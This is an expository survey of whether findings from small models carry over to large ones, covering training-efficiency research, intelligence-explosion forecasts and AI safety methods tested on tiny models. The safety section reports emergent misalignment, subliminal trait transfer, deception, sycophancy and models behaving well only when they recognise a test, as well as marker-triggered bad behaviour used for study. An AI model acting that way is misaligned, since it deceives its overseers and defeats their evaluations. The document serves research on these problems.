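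Prime Intellect, an AI company, did this with changes that agents had found while trying to train a model in fewer steps. In one thorough round, the removals improved the record by about 20 steps, because some of the accepted changes had been slowing training. The agent also readjusted some hyperparameters in that round, which may account for part of the gain. These removal rounds made up only about 5% of all runs.

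*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents' findings hold up under longer training. The agents had modified a language-model training program, with 10 minutes of training per attempt. The three goals were to reach a fixed quality in less time, with fewer tokens, or with fewer weight updates. The team then trained two winning programs for each goal, along with the original program, for 60 minutes each.

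The winners did well at first. One took 30 minutes to reach a quality that took the original program about 48 minutes, and it used 43% fewer tokens. But the original caught up after roughly 42 to 51 minutes in the four cases where a time was reported, and by 60 minutes it was ahead of all six winners. Its final loss was 0.930 bits per byte of text, compared with 0.937 to 0.977 for the others.

The learning rate probably explains much of this reversal. The agents had designed schedules for a 10-minute run, and in two of the programs the rate fell to zero or nearly zero within half an hour, so the models could learn little more. The architectural ideas may still have been useful. When Chen and colleagues gave an agent a library of the discoveries and let it search again with one-hour runs, the resulting program reached 0.911 with the same number of parameters as the original. This shows that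 the library was a good starting point, but because the new search could adapt or drop ideas that didn't work over an hour, it doesn't show that the original findings transferred unchanged.

A confirmation round can filter out most changes that won by luck. Suppose an agent tried 700 changes and kept 20. The researcher retrains the model with each of the 20 separately, using four new seeds, and also runs the unchanged model with four new seeds. This takes 84 runs, which adds 12% to the runs used in the search. The standard error of each comparison is 0.71 times the noise of a single run. If the researcher accepts only changes that win by at least two standard errors, a worthless change has about a 2% chance of passing, so fewer than one would pass on average even if all 20 were worthless. The researcher can then test the changes that pass on a larger model, retuning the learning rate for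 the longer run, and do another round of removing them one at a time.

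## When a method's advantage grows or shrinks with scale

A change can really help a small model but hurt a large one. Retraining the small model with new seeds won't reveal this, because it only filters out changes that appeared to help by chance. To detect it, a researcher has to measure the advantage at several sizes and see whether it grows or shrinks.

### Repeating scarce data

When the text developers want is scarce, they usually train on it several times. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, tested how many passes work best. Each of their scarce collections held 100 million tokens and made up 80% of the training data. The rest was general web text, so each extra pass lengthened training by 125 million tokens.

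A model with 35 million parameters had a lower loss after 36 passes over a Wikipedia-based collection than after 24. At 80 million parameters, 24 passes gave the lower loss, by 0.139 nats (the unit of a loss that uses natural logarithms). On Proof-Pile-2, a mathematical collection, 16 passes gave a lower loss than 8 at 50 million parameters, but a loss 0.104 higher at 80 million. At 520 million, the loss was lower with 8 passes by more than 0.5 in two separate experiments, and it was lower in all 12 pairs of runs. Choosing 16 passes based on the 50-million-parameter result would therefore have doubled the number of training tokens and produced a much worse model at 520 million.

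Suppose option *b* beats option *a* by *m* at the small size, and moving to the large size changes their losses by δ(*b*) and δ(*a*). At the large size, *a* is then ahead by

$$G = \delta(b) - \delta(a) - m$$

and the ranking reverses if *G* is positive. Extra runs at the small size give a better estimate of *m*, but no information about either δ.

Longer training lowers the loss, but repeating the same text can raise the loss on new text of the same kind. Wang and Kanamori fitted a statistical model in which this harm grows faster with network size than the benefit does, presumably because larger networks memorize more easily. In their fitted model, the ranking of two repetition counts can reverse only once as network size increases.

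They also tested a remedy. For each count, they measured how far its loss was from the best at 35, 50 and 80 million parameters, extended that trend to the target size, and kept the three most promising counts. They tried this on collections of biomedical text and court decisions, with targets of 200 and 520 million parameters. In every case, the three included the best of the seven counts tested at the target size. At 520 million, the best of the three had a lower loss than the count that did best at 80 million, by 0.854 on one collection and 2.492 on the other. Keeping the top three counts at 80 million instead of using the trend gave losses 0.213 and 0.658 higher than the trend's three did. Wang and Kanamori estimate that their method takes about a third of the compute of trying all seven counts at 520 million.

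### Expressing an advantage as saved compute

A loss difference of 0.02 can matter little in a small model and a lot in a large one, so researchers usually convert it into compute. The *compute multiplier* is the compute the old method would need to reach the new method's loss, divided by the compute the new method used. A multiplier of 1.3 means the old method needs 30% more compute.

Suppose the old method's loss follows $E + aC^{-\alpha}$ and the new one's follows $E + a'C^{-\alpha'}$, where *C* is compute. Setting the two losses equal gives

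$$M(C) = \left(\frac{a}{a'}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,\alpha'/\alpha - 1}$$

The multiplier is the same at every scale only if the exponents are equal, in which case measuring it once is enough. Even a slight difference between them makes the multiplier keep growing or shrinking with scale. For example, with exponents of 0.10 for the old method and 0.11 for the new one, the multiplier grows by 26% with every tenfold increase in compute.

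Multipliers are very sensitive to small errors in the loss. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that with an exponent of 0.05, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a 40% change in compute. In the invented example of two designs with five seeds each, the standard deviation of 0.009 would correspond to about a 5% change in compute.

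### Do newer optimizers lose their lead?

AdamW is a training algorithm, or *optimizer*, that treats each weight separately, while newer optimizers such as Muon and SOAP work on whole matrices of weights. Several papers report that a new optimizer trains language models twice as fast as AdamW.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared eleven optimizers, tuning each one separately, and found that many of the reported speedups over AdamW came from a badly tuned baseline. In a widely copied recipe for a 100-million-parameter model, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. Against well-tuned AdamW, the best speedup fell from 1.4 times at 130 million parameters to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with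 compute-optimal data.

Qiu and colleagues, by contrast, found that Muon, SOAP and a third matrix-based optimizer kept a speedup of around 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when they scaled the learning rate by μP and reduced weight decay as the models got wider. When they used the small model's settings for the larger models, the speedup quickly disappeared. When they scaled Muon's settings by a rule that suits AdamW, Muon's speedup dropped below 1.1 times at 1.4 billion parameters. An advantage can therefore seem to shrink with scale because the researcher tuned the large models less well than the small ones.

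This may have happened to Wen and colleagues. They extrapolated each optimizer's best settings from smaller models, but for Muon they adjusted only the learning rate for size, and they checked the extrapolation with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters only for AdamW. Qiu and colleagues tried doubling and halving the learning rate and weight decay of their larger models, and found no improvement for any optimizer. Their evidence for a steady lead is therefore somewhat stronger, at least up to 1.4 billion parameters. The studies also used different batch sizes and amounts of data, which could account for part of the disagreement.

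*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon still beat AdamW in a much larger run, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model (about 8 billion parameters used per token) on 1 trillion tokens. The run doesn't directly test the 7-billion-parameter forecast, because it used batches twice as large as the forecast assumed and far more data per active parameter. Larger batches favor Muon, and Wen and colleagues found that its speedup grows with the amount of data.

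The result also depends on whether the researcher measures training in steps or in time. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on image-generating models of 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon had a lower loss after the same number of steps at every size, but AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less time.

Poor tuning can reverse a trend. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) compares ordinary weight decay for Muon with a version that weakens as the learning rate falls. With the same settings for both, the new version's lead shrank from 0.035 to 0.024 bits per byte as models grew from 1.9 to 15 million active parameters. After Xin tuned both versions, the lead was much smaller but grew with model size, from 0.0036 to 0.0051 bits per byte. At the smallest size, tuning cut the compute multiplier from 1.52 to 1.03. The growth is uncertain because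 it is based on three sizes, two of them with a single seed, and some of the best settings lay outside the range tested. Xin warns against extrapolating it.

### Architectures with a growing lead

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained ten architectures at several sizes and found that the best one changed with scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how the gap between two architectures grows, comparing transformers of up to 29 million parameters with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that transformers replaced. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives a ratio of about 77.

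Most later improvements to the transformer, including newer position encoding, normalization and activation functions, save about the same proportion of compute at every size tested, because a 2017-style transformer and a modern one had nearly the same exponent. The savings also overlap. Together, all the changes since the LSTM gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

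Gundlach and colleagues then asked how much of the field's progress in training efficiency depends on scale. At 2023 compute levels, they accounted for a total gain of about 3,360 times over the LSTM. The switch to transformers contributes a factor of 352, the move from Kaplan's sizing rule to Chinchilla's 3.7, and everything else 2.6. The first two changes depend on scale, and together they make up 88% of the gain, measured in logarithms because the factors multiply. For a model trained with only 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain could be as low as 20 times.

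These totals are extrapolated from tiny models to budgets of about 10²² operations, and a small error in the LSTM's exponent would change them a lot. The finding that the gap widens is therefore more reliable than any particular figure, though Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that tuning LSTMs more thoroughly at every size might narrow the gap.

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) directly checks a prediction that a method's advantage grows with scale. The method enlarges a model partway through training. Curves fitted between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations gave a multiplier of 1.6 at the top of that range, 1.8 at 1.23 × 10²¹ and 2.7 at 10²⁵. The researchers then trained a model with the new method at eight times the largest compute used in the fit, and its loss landed on the predicted curve. This result supports the 1.8 estimate, but the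 2.7 estimate is for a budget another 8,000 times larger.

### Fitting a trend to three sizes

Here is an invented example. A researcher measures a new method's compute multiplier at three budgets:

| Training operations | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁰ | 10²¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.00 (predicted) |

The multiplier falls by 0.10 with each tenfold increase in compute, so a straight line predicts no saving at 10²¹ operations. Fitting the line to the logarithm of the multiplier, as the formula above suggests, predicts a multiplier of 1.01. A researcher who measured only the first point would expect the new method to save about 23% of the compute (1 − 1/1.30). Training both methods once at all three budgets takes 2.2 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a quarter of one run at 10²¹.

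The prediction is less certain than any of the measurements. For three equally spaced points, the line's value one step beyond the last is

$$\hat{M}_4 = -\tfrac{2}{3}M_1 + \tfrac{1}{3}M_2 + \tfrac{4}{3}M_3$$

If each measurement has a standard error of 0.025, the prediction has a standard error of 0.025 × √(4/9 + 1/9 + 16/9) = 0.038. The 95% range at 10²¹ is therefore about 0.93 to 1.07, which includes both a small saving and a small loss. At 10²³, the prediction is 0.80, with a 95% range of 0.66 to 0.94.

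Those ranges assume the trend is a straight line. Suppose instead that the multiplier starts at 1.31 and the part above 1 shrinks by 38% with each tenfold increase. The multipliers are then 1.31, 1.19 and 1.12, all within one standard error of the measurements. But this curve gives 1.07 at 10²¹ and 1.03 at 10²³, and never falls below 1. Three points can show that an advantage is shrinking, but not whether it will disappear. If the decision matters, the researcher needs a fourth measurement closer to the target.

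Uncertainty about the baseline's irreducible loss is another source of error. *LeRoPE* (2026) tests a change to position encoding that lowered the loss at every size, with estimated multipliers of about 1.03 to 1.05. Any irreducible loss between 0.3 and 1.0 fitted the baseline's results well, but the choice of value shifted the estimated multipliers by up to 0.14. Some fell below 1, which is impossible for a method with a lower loss. Interpolating between the baseline's measured losses avoids the problem except at the largest size, where the better method's loss is lower than any measured for the baseline.

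*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes applying this kind of test to every proposed change to the pretraining recipe. The developers measured each change on a *scaling ladder*, a series of increasingly large models, and accepted it if it reliably saved compute across the sizes without making training less stable or lowering benchmark scores. They could not distinguish a multiplier within 5% of 1 from noise. They periodically combined many proposals and trained the next-largest model to check the projection. The smaller models also had to reflect the final run's limited supply of data, a precaution that Wang and Kanamori's reversals support.

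### Ideas that help only at scale

Small tests can also lead researchers to discard good ideas. If the earlier method, with an exponent of 0.11 against the baseline's 0.10, had a multiplier of 0.8 at 10¹⁸ operations, it would look clearly worse than the baseline. But the two would be level by 10¹⁹, and by 10²⁵ the new method would need a quarter of the baseline's compute.

A filter based on tiny models is biased against ideas whose advantage grows with scale. Among ideas that are equally good at the target size, those whose advantage grew the most looked worst in the tiny models, so the filter discards them first and keeps ideas whose advantage is constant or shrinking. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms lower performance in small models but would raise it in large ones.

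It's hard to know how many ideas researchers have lost by testing them first in small models, because nobody trains a large model with a method that failed in small ones. Chinchilla's sizing rule could have been lost this way. At the scales Kaplan and colleagues tested, it was about as efficient as theirs, so a comparison there would have given no reason to switch. The transformer would have passed such a test, since it already had a large lead over the LSTM in tiny models.

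The advantage of mixture-of-experts models may also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues assume that these models reduce the compute needed by a constant factor of 2. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organization Forethought, cites two studies in which the saving grows with compute. One study estimates a factor of 7 at 10²² operations and the other a factor of 20 at 10²⁰. These estimates differ widely, but both are well above 2. Forethought also cites a result in the opposite direction, that filtering training data helps at small compute budgets but becomes harmful at large enough ones.

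Beam's rule is sensible for choosing the next model's recipe, but requiring a method to save compute at every size would mean rejecting the invented method at 10¹⁸. A developer could keep a separate list of changes whose multiplier is still below 1 but rising, and set aside some compute to test them at the next size up. Measuring the slope takes more runs than a single comparison, so this is practical only when researchers have another reason to expect a change to improve with scale.

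### The dispute over automated AI research

Scale dependence also matters for forecasts of what will happen if AI systems take over AI research. In a *software intelligence explosion*, these systems would find better algorithms, which would make them better researchers, and progress would keep accelerating without additional chips. In many models of this process, the outcome depends on whether the following ratio is high enough:

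$$r = \frac{\text{growth rate of algorithmic efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research inputs}}$$

Estimates of the numerator of *r* come from years when training compute was growing rapidly. If part of the measured gain came from using known algorithms at larger scale, progress with fixed compute would be slower than the estimates suggest, and the estimated *r* is too high.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this argument but thinks the correction is small. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. If the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, the measured gain is 3.3-fold. For a fairer estimate, the company would train a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 algorithms would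 need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match this model, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold.

The bias is small because compute only tripled between the measurements. A multiplier that grows by 26% with each tenfold increase in compute rises by 12% when compute triples, but doubles when compute grows a thousandfold. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, using recent algorithms as the baseline. A comparison with the LSTM spans many years of growth in compute.

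Even a modest correction could matter, though. In Davidson's example, the correction lowers the growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter. GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that efficiency is improving at close to the minimum rate needed for an intelligence explosion. An explosion occurred in 49% of its simulations, and the rate of efficiency progress was the largest source of uncertainty.

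Others think scale dependence could have a much larger effect. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' estimates, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months if compute had stayed fixed at 10¹⁸ operations. Even that slower rate comes almost entirely from the switch to transformers. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

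They also argue that limited compute may stop researchers from finding new algorithms. Davidson's correction doesn't address this, because it adjusts the measured value of algorithms already found. Many automated researchers sharing a fixed supply of chips would each have little compute for experiments. They would have to rely on small proxies, and could discard ideas that help only at scale. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast with Davidson and his colleague James Tillman, discusses this problem.

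Forethought's notes add a reason why scale dependence might make an explosion *more* likely. If each level of compute makes new algorithms worth using, researchers with a future data center could find many improvements that they can't detect today. In that case, past progress at 10¹⁸ operations would be a poor guide to progress at 10²⁷. This is possible, but no measurements support it yet.

AI companies hold most of the data that could settle the dispute. Davidson asks them to publish the figures behind his two calculations, the gain at the new model's scale and the gain with the previous model's compute. If the two are close, scale dependence has little effect on *r*. A company could also study the problem of discovery by testing each change adopted in its largest models on tiny models and counting how many a small-scale filter would have rejected. If the filter would have rejected only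 a few, limited experiment budgets would be much less of an obstacle to automated researchers.

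## Using tiny models to develop AI safety methods

Researchers can test a method for lowering loss on a language model of any size, but they can test a method for removing deception only on a model that deceives. A small model used to develop a safety method must therefore already have the unwanted property or be trained to have it. The method then succeeds only if it still works on a more capable model, which may not exist yet.

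Researchers first tested several AI safety ideas on networks as small as digit classifiers. When they moved to language models, the general ideas usually carried over better than the details.

### The omniscaling argument

*Omniscaling to MNIST*, a blog post by a researcher who worked on three such projects, proposes using MNIST, an old collection of handwritten digits, as a strict filter for ideas. Future AI may look very different from today's, but good ideas should work at every size, so a method meant for powerful future systems should also work on MNIST. The researcher drops any idea that can't be applied to MNIST or fails there. If an idea works, it *might* be good, and the researcher moves on to more realistic experiments.

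The post gives two reasons for doing this. First, it is fast. The post's example code trains 256 digit classifiers for 10 passes over the data each in 15 seconds on one graphics processor. Second, the filter guards against methods that rely on accidental features of current language models.

The author then explains that the assumption is false because language models work well by exploiting structure in text that images of digits lack. Some important properties, such as introspection and the ability to do AI research, also appear only in large systems. The filter is less useful if powerful AI comes from scaling up today's language models, because those models are then better evidence than MNIST. The author still recommends the mindset as a matter of research taste. Asking why a method would or wouldn't work on MNIST forces a researcher to identify the structure it depends on and consider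 whether dangerous systems will have that structure.

A commenter on the post agreed with starting small but thought MNIST was the wrong choice, because even a linear classifier nearly solves it. They thought many good ideas start working only above some minimum scale, and many bad ones work only on very easy data. They suggested Fashion-MNIST or Tiny ImageNet, which are harder but still quick to train on. MNIST-1D would also address part of this objection.

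Suppose, for example, that 10 of 100 ideas would work on a large model. If 8 of those 10 and 27 of the other 90 pass a test on MNIST, the share of good ideas rises from 10% to 8/35, or 23%. If only 3 of the 10 pass, along with the same 27 others, the researcher has lost seven good ideas and the share is 3/30, still 10%. Nobody seems to have measured these pass rates for safety methods, and the post's three projects can't be used to estimate them because all three succeeded.

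At least one method would have failed a test on a very small model. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes using gradients to trace a loss of safety back to the training data. The method's AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, was 0.507 with a model of 0.5 billion parameters, 0.590 with 14 billion and 0.552 with 32 billion. Even the best result is weak, but a researcher who tried only the smallest model would have seen almost no signal.

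### Removing knowledge from a model

The first of the three projects, *gradient routing*, confines chosen knowledge to one part of a network so that developers can delete it later. The method worked on MNIST within hours of the idea. *Gradient Routing* (2024) then used it to confine virology knowledge in a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. After deletion and some retraining on virology text, loss was 0.182 higher on text relevant to bioweapons but only 0.032 higher on general educational text.

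Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a newer version. They reserve a few attention heads and hidden units for the unwanted subject, and treat each training example according to its label:

- Examples labeled as unwanted update only the reserved weights.
- Examples labeled as safe run with the reserved weights switched off, so the model learns to manage without them.
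- Unlabeled examples update everything.

At the end of training, the developers set the weights reserved for unwanted knowledge to zero. Some of that knowledge leaks into the other weights from unlabeled examples, but the leakage fell as model size increased from 8 to 64 million parameters, in models trained on English and Spanish stories. This trend is more encouraging than success at a single size.

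The team also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the knowledge took 92 million tokens of retraining, compared with 13 million for a standard method applied after training. Strictly filtering the training data also raised the requirement to 92 million tokens, but the new method left the model knowing less biology for the same loss on general text. The new method needed about 6% more compute. Shilov and colleagues had changed which gradients it blocks, because the original version disrupted the rest of the model more, so the idea from MNIST carried over with a modified procedure.

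The second project concerned *unlearning*, which means training a model to appear ignorant of something. On MNIST, the researchers fine-tuned a classifier until its outputs almost matched those of a network that had never trained on the digits 2 to 9. The fine-tuned classifier still relearned those digits much more easily than that network did, so its weights had kept some of the knowledge. A tiny model suits this kind of question because one counterexample is enough to show that the right outputs don't guarantee that the knowledge is gone. To remove it, the team trained a new, randomly initialized network to imitate the unlearned one, which copies the behavior but not the hidden knowledge. According to *Omniscaling to MNIST*, language-model experiments gave essentially the same results.

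### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass on a trait through unrelated data. They prompted a *teacher* model to love owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and filtered out anything that referred to the trait. They then fine-tuned a copy of the same model, the *student*, on those numbers, and it also came to prefer owls. This effect, called *subliminal learning*, occurred mainly when teacher and student started from the same weights.

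An MNIST version of the subliminal learning experiment was built to check that the effect wasn't specific to language models. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. Their network has two hidden layers of 256 units and 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three with no meaning.

1. The teacher trains on 50,000 digit images, using only the ten digit outputs.
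2. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did. It trains on 60,000 images of pure noise, learning to match only the teacher's three meaningless outputs.
3. The researchers test the student on real digits.

The student never trained on digits or their labels, yet it classified 55.3% of the test digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

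The two networks share a starting point, so the steps that help the student match the meaningless outputs also tend to move it slightly toward the teacher's ability to read digits. Kitkana and Arora measured the overlap between the gradient for matching the outputs and the gradient for classifying digits. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical directions, it averaged only 0.0075, but it was positive on 78% of steps. They then removed the shared part whenever it was positive:

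$$\tilde{g}_{\text{match}} = g_{\text{match}} - \frac{g_{\text{match}} \cdot g_{\text{digits}}}{\lVert g_{\text{digits}} \rVert^2}\, g_{\text{digits}}$$

Digit accuracy fell to 10.1%, but the student learned to match the meaningless outputs as well as before. The tiny overlap therefore causes the effect in this network.

In language models, the effect depends on conditions that the MNIST version doesn't have. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, instructing the teacher to love an animal shifts its internal activations in a roughly constant direction, and the student learns a similar shift. Undoing the shift in the student removed more than half of the acquired preference.

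These students used *LoRA*, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. The *rank* of the correction limits how complex it can be. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is strongest at intermediate ranks and disappears when all the weights are trained. In one experiment, the share of answers naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, but only to 22.0% at rank 256. When they left out the system prompt used in training, the share at rank 32 was 12.9%. The MNIST student acquires the trait even though all its weights are trained, so the two effects probably have at least partly different causes.

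The MNIST and language-model versions of the effect also respond differently to the same remedy. *Liminal training* penalizes the student early in training for moving away from its original outputs. Earlier work had found that it suppresses the effect in small language models, but on MNIST it lowered digit accuracy only from 55.3% to 49.0%. Cloud and colleagues' MNIST experiment is good evidence that traits can pass through unrelated data in networks other than language models, but it is a poor guide to which remedy will work in a language model.

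### Toy models of superposition

Researchers who want to check a model for dangerous behavior would like to know what each of its neurons represents. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied a possible reason, which is that a network can store more *features* (properties of its input) than it has dimensions. Their toy network compresses a list of feature values *x* into fewer numbers with a matrix *W*, then tries to reconstruct it:

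$$\hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

The network had two dimensions in which to represent five features. When all five were usually active, it stored only the two most important. When each feature was zero 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

When five feature directions of length 1 form a regular pentagon, a feature with value 1 adds 0.31 to each of its two neighbors and −0.81 to each of the other two features. ReLU removes the negative values, and a bias *b* of −0.31 cancels the 0.31. But if both neighbors of an inactive feature are active, it receives 0.62, and 0.31 remains after the bias. Packing features this tightly therefore works only if they are seldom active together.

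Elhage and colleagues expected superposition, and the mix of neurons with one meaning and neurons with several, to carry over to real networks. They were much less certain about the geometric shapes. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) recounts how the superposition work led to *sparse autoencoders*, which researchers now use to find interpretable features in language models. The caution about shapes was justified, because language models don't show the toy network's regular shapes. Related features cluster together, and the months of the year form a circle.

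Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, attribute the difference to the toy data, in which features were mostly independent. They trained a similar network to record which of 10,000 common words appear in passages from Wikipedia. Words that often occur together, such as "December" and "Christmas", can help reconstruct each other, so giving them similar directions improves the reconstruction. The network produced both the clusters and the circle of months. This shows that more realistic data, with correlated features, is enough to create these shapes in a small network, though they could have further causes in a language model.

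### Small models that become misaligned

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. This is called *emergent misalignment*. Researchers could test fixes with little compute on a small model that shows this behavior, but whether a small model shows it depends heavily on the training data.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models of up to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, with two random seeds each. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both seeds. Three others became misaligned with one seed.

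Fine-tuning on medical data has a stronger effect than fine-tuning on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work in which a 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after medical fine-tuning but 0% after fine-tuning on insecure code. An 8-billion-parameter model from the same family gave misaligned answers 0 to 9% of the time after medical fine-tuning. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% after fine-tuning on medical, financial and sports data, respectively. The studies used different questions and scoring, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

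The choice of small model also limits which fixes a researcher can find. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models learned most of the coding task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early often prevented the problem. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early preserved at least 90% of the learned skill. All seven runs used models with 30 billion parameters or more. A researcher fine-tuning smaller models on the same code would have seen no misalignment, and so could not have tested whether stopping early prevents it.

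### AI agents that develop safety methods

Because experiments on small models are quick, AI agents can run many of them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The target models had about 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, and each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

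The agents tried to close the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one:

$$\text{closed fraction} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}$$

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap closed on each of three to five benchmarks, so a method received zero overall if its score on any one benchmark did not improve. The team also rejected methods that significantly reduced performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

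The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on benchmarks that the agents never saw. The team then applied one leading method per failure to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains persisted. Because the team had chosen these methods by their scores on the unseen benchmarks, simulated conversations that played no part in the choice are a cleaner test. In those conversations, the methods improved on the original models in almost every comparison at both sizes, which is good evidence that they transfer over a modest range of model sizes.

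Three further runs used much larger models, but they don't extend that range. In two of them, the agents searched for new methods directly on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. In the third, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and could change only the training data. It found about 2,400 training examples that brought the alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. These runs show that the search works on large models. To test transfer, the team would have to apply the methods found at 2 billion parameters, unchanged, to the larger models.

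The approach also needs failures that someone can already measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that when research results are hard to check, automated work could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers would then be confident in a misaligned model.

### Behavior that may have no small version

The main objection to developing safety methods on tiny models is that some dangerous behavior may require a model to understand its situation. For example, a model might behave well only when it recognizes that it is being tested. A digit classifier can't do this, and a small language model may not be able to either.

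The evidence on size is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) measured how well a simple *probe* of a model's internal activations could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. It reported that this signal grows with size as a power law. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5, and found no such law. In the Gemma 2 family, the signal fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion, on the same scale as AUC. The strongest signal, 0.873, came from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters.

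But when Manek asked that Llama model directly whether a prompt was a test, only 51% of its usable answers were right, about as good as guessing. Small models can therefore contain information that distinguishes tests from ordinary use without being able to act on it. Researchers can use models of this size to study how models represent the difference, but not how a model might exploit it.

One option is to study how a model behaves when it recognizes a test separately from how it recognizes one. A researcher could train a small model to behave well when a marker appears in the input and badly otherwise, then check whether a safety method finds or removes the bad behavior. The marker stands in for recognizing a test. This seems a reasonable way to study how a cue controls behavior and how well training removes the cue's effect. It doesn't show how a capable model would recognize a test without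 a marker, or whether it would start behaving differently during tests without being trained to.

A safety method that works in a small model can fail in a more capable one even if its scores improve. Suppose a training method lowers measured deception in a small model by making it more honest. The same training might teach a more capable model to recognize tests and be honest only during them. Measured deception would fall in both models, so the method would appear to have transferred. Chen and colleagues guarded against this in their runs on larger models by rejecting any method that increased awareness of being evaluated.
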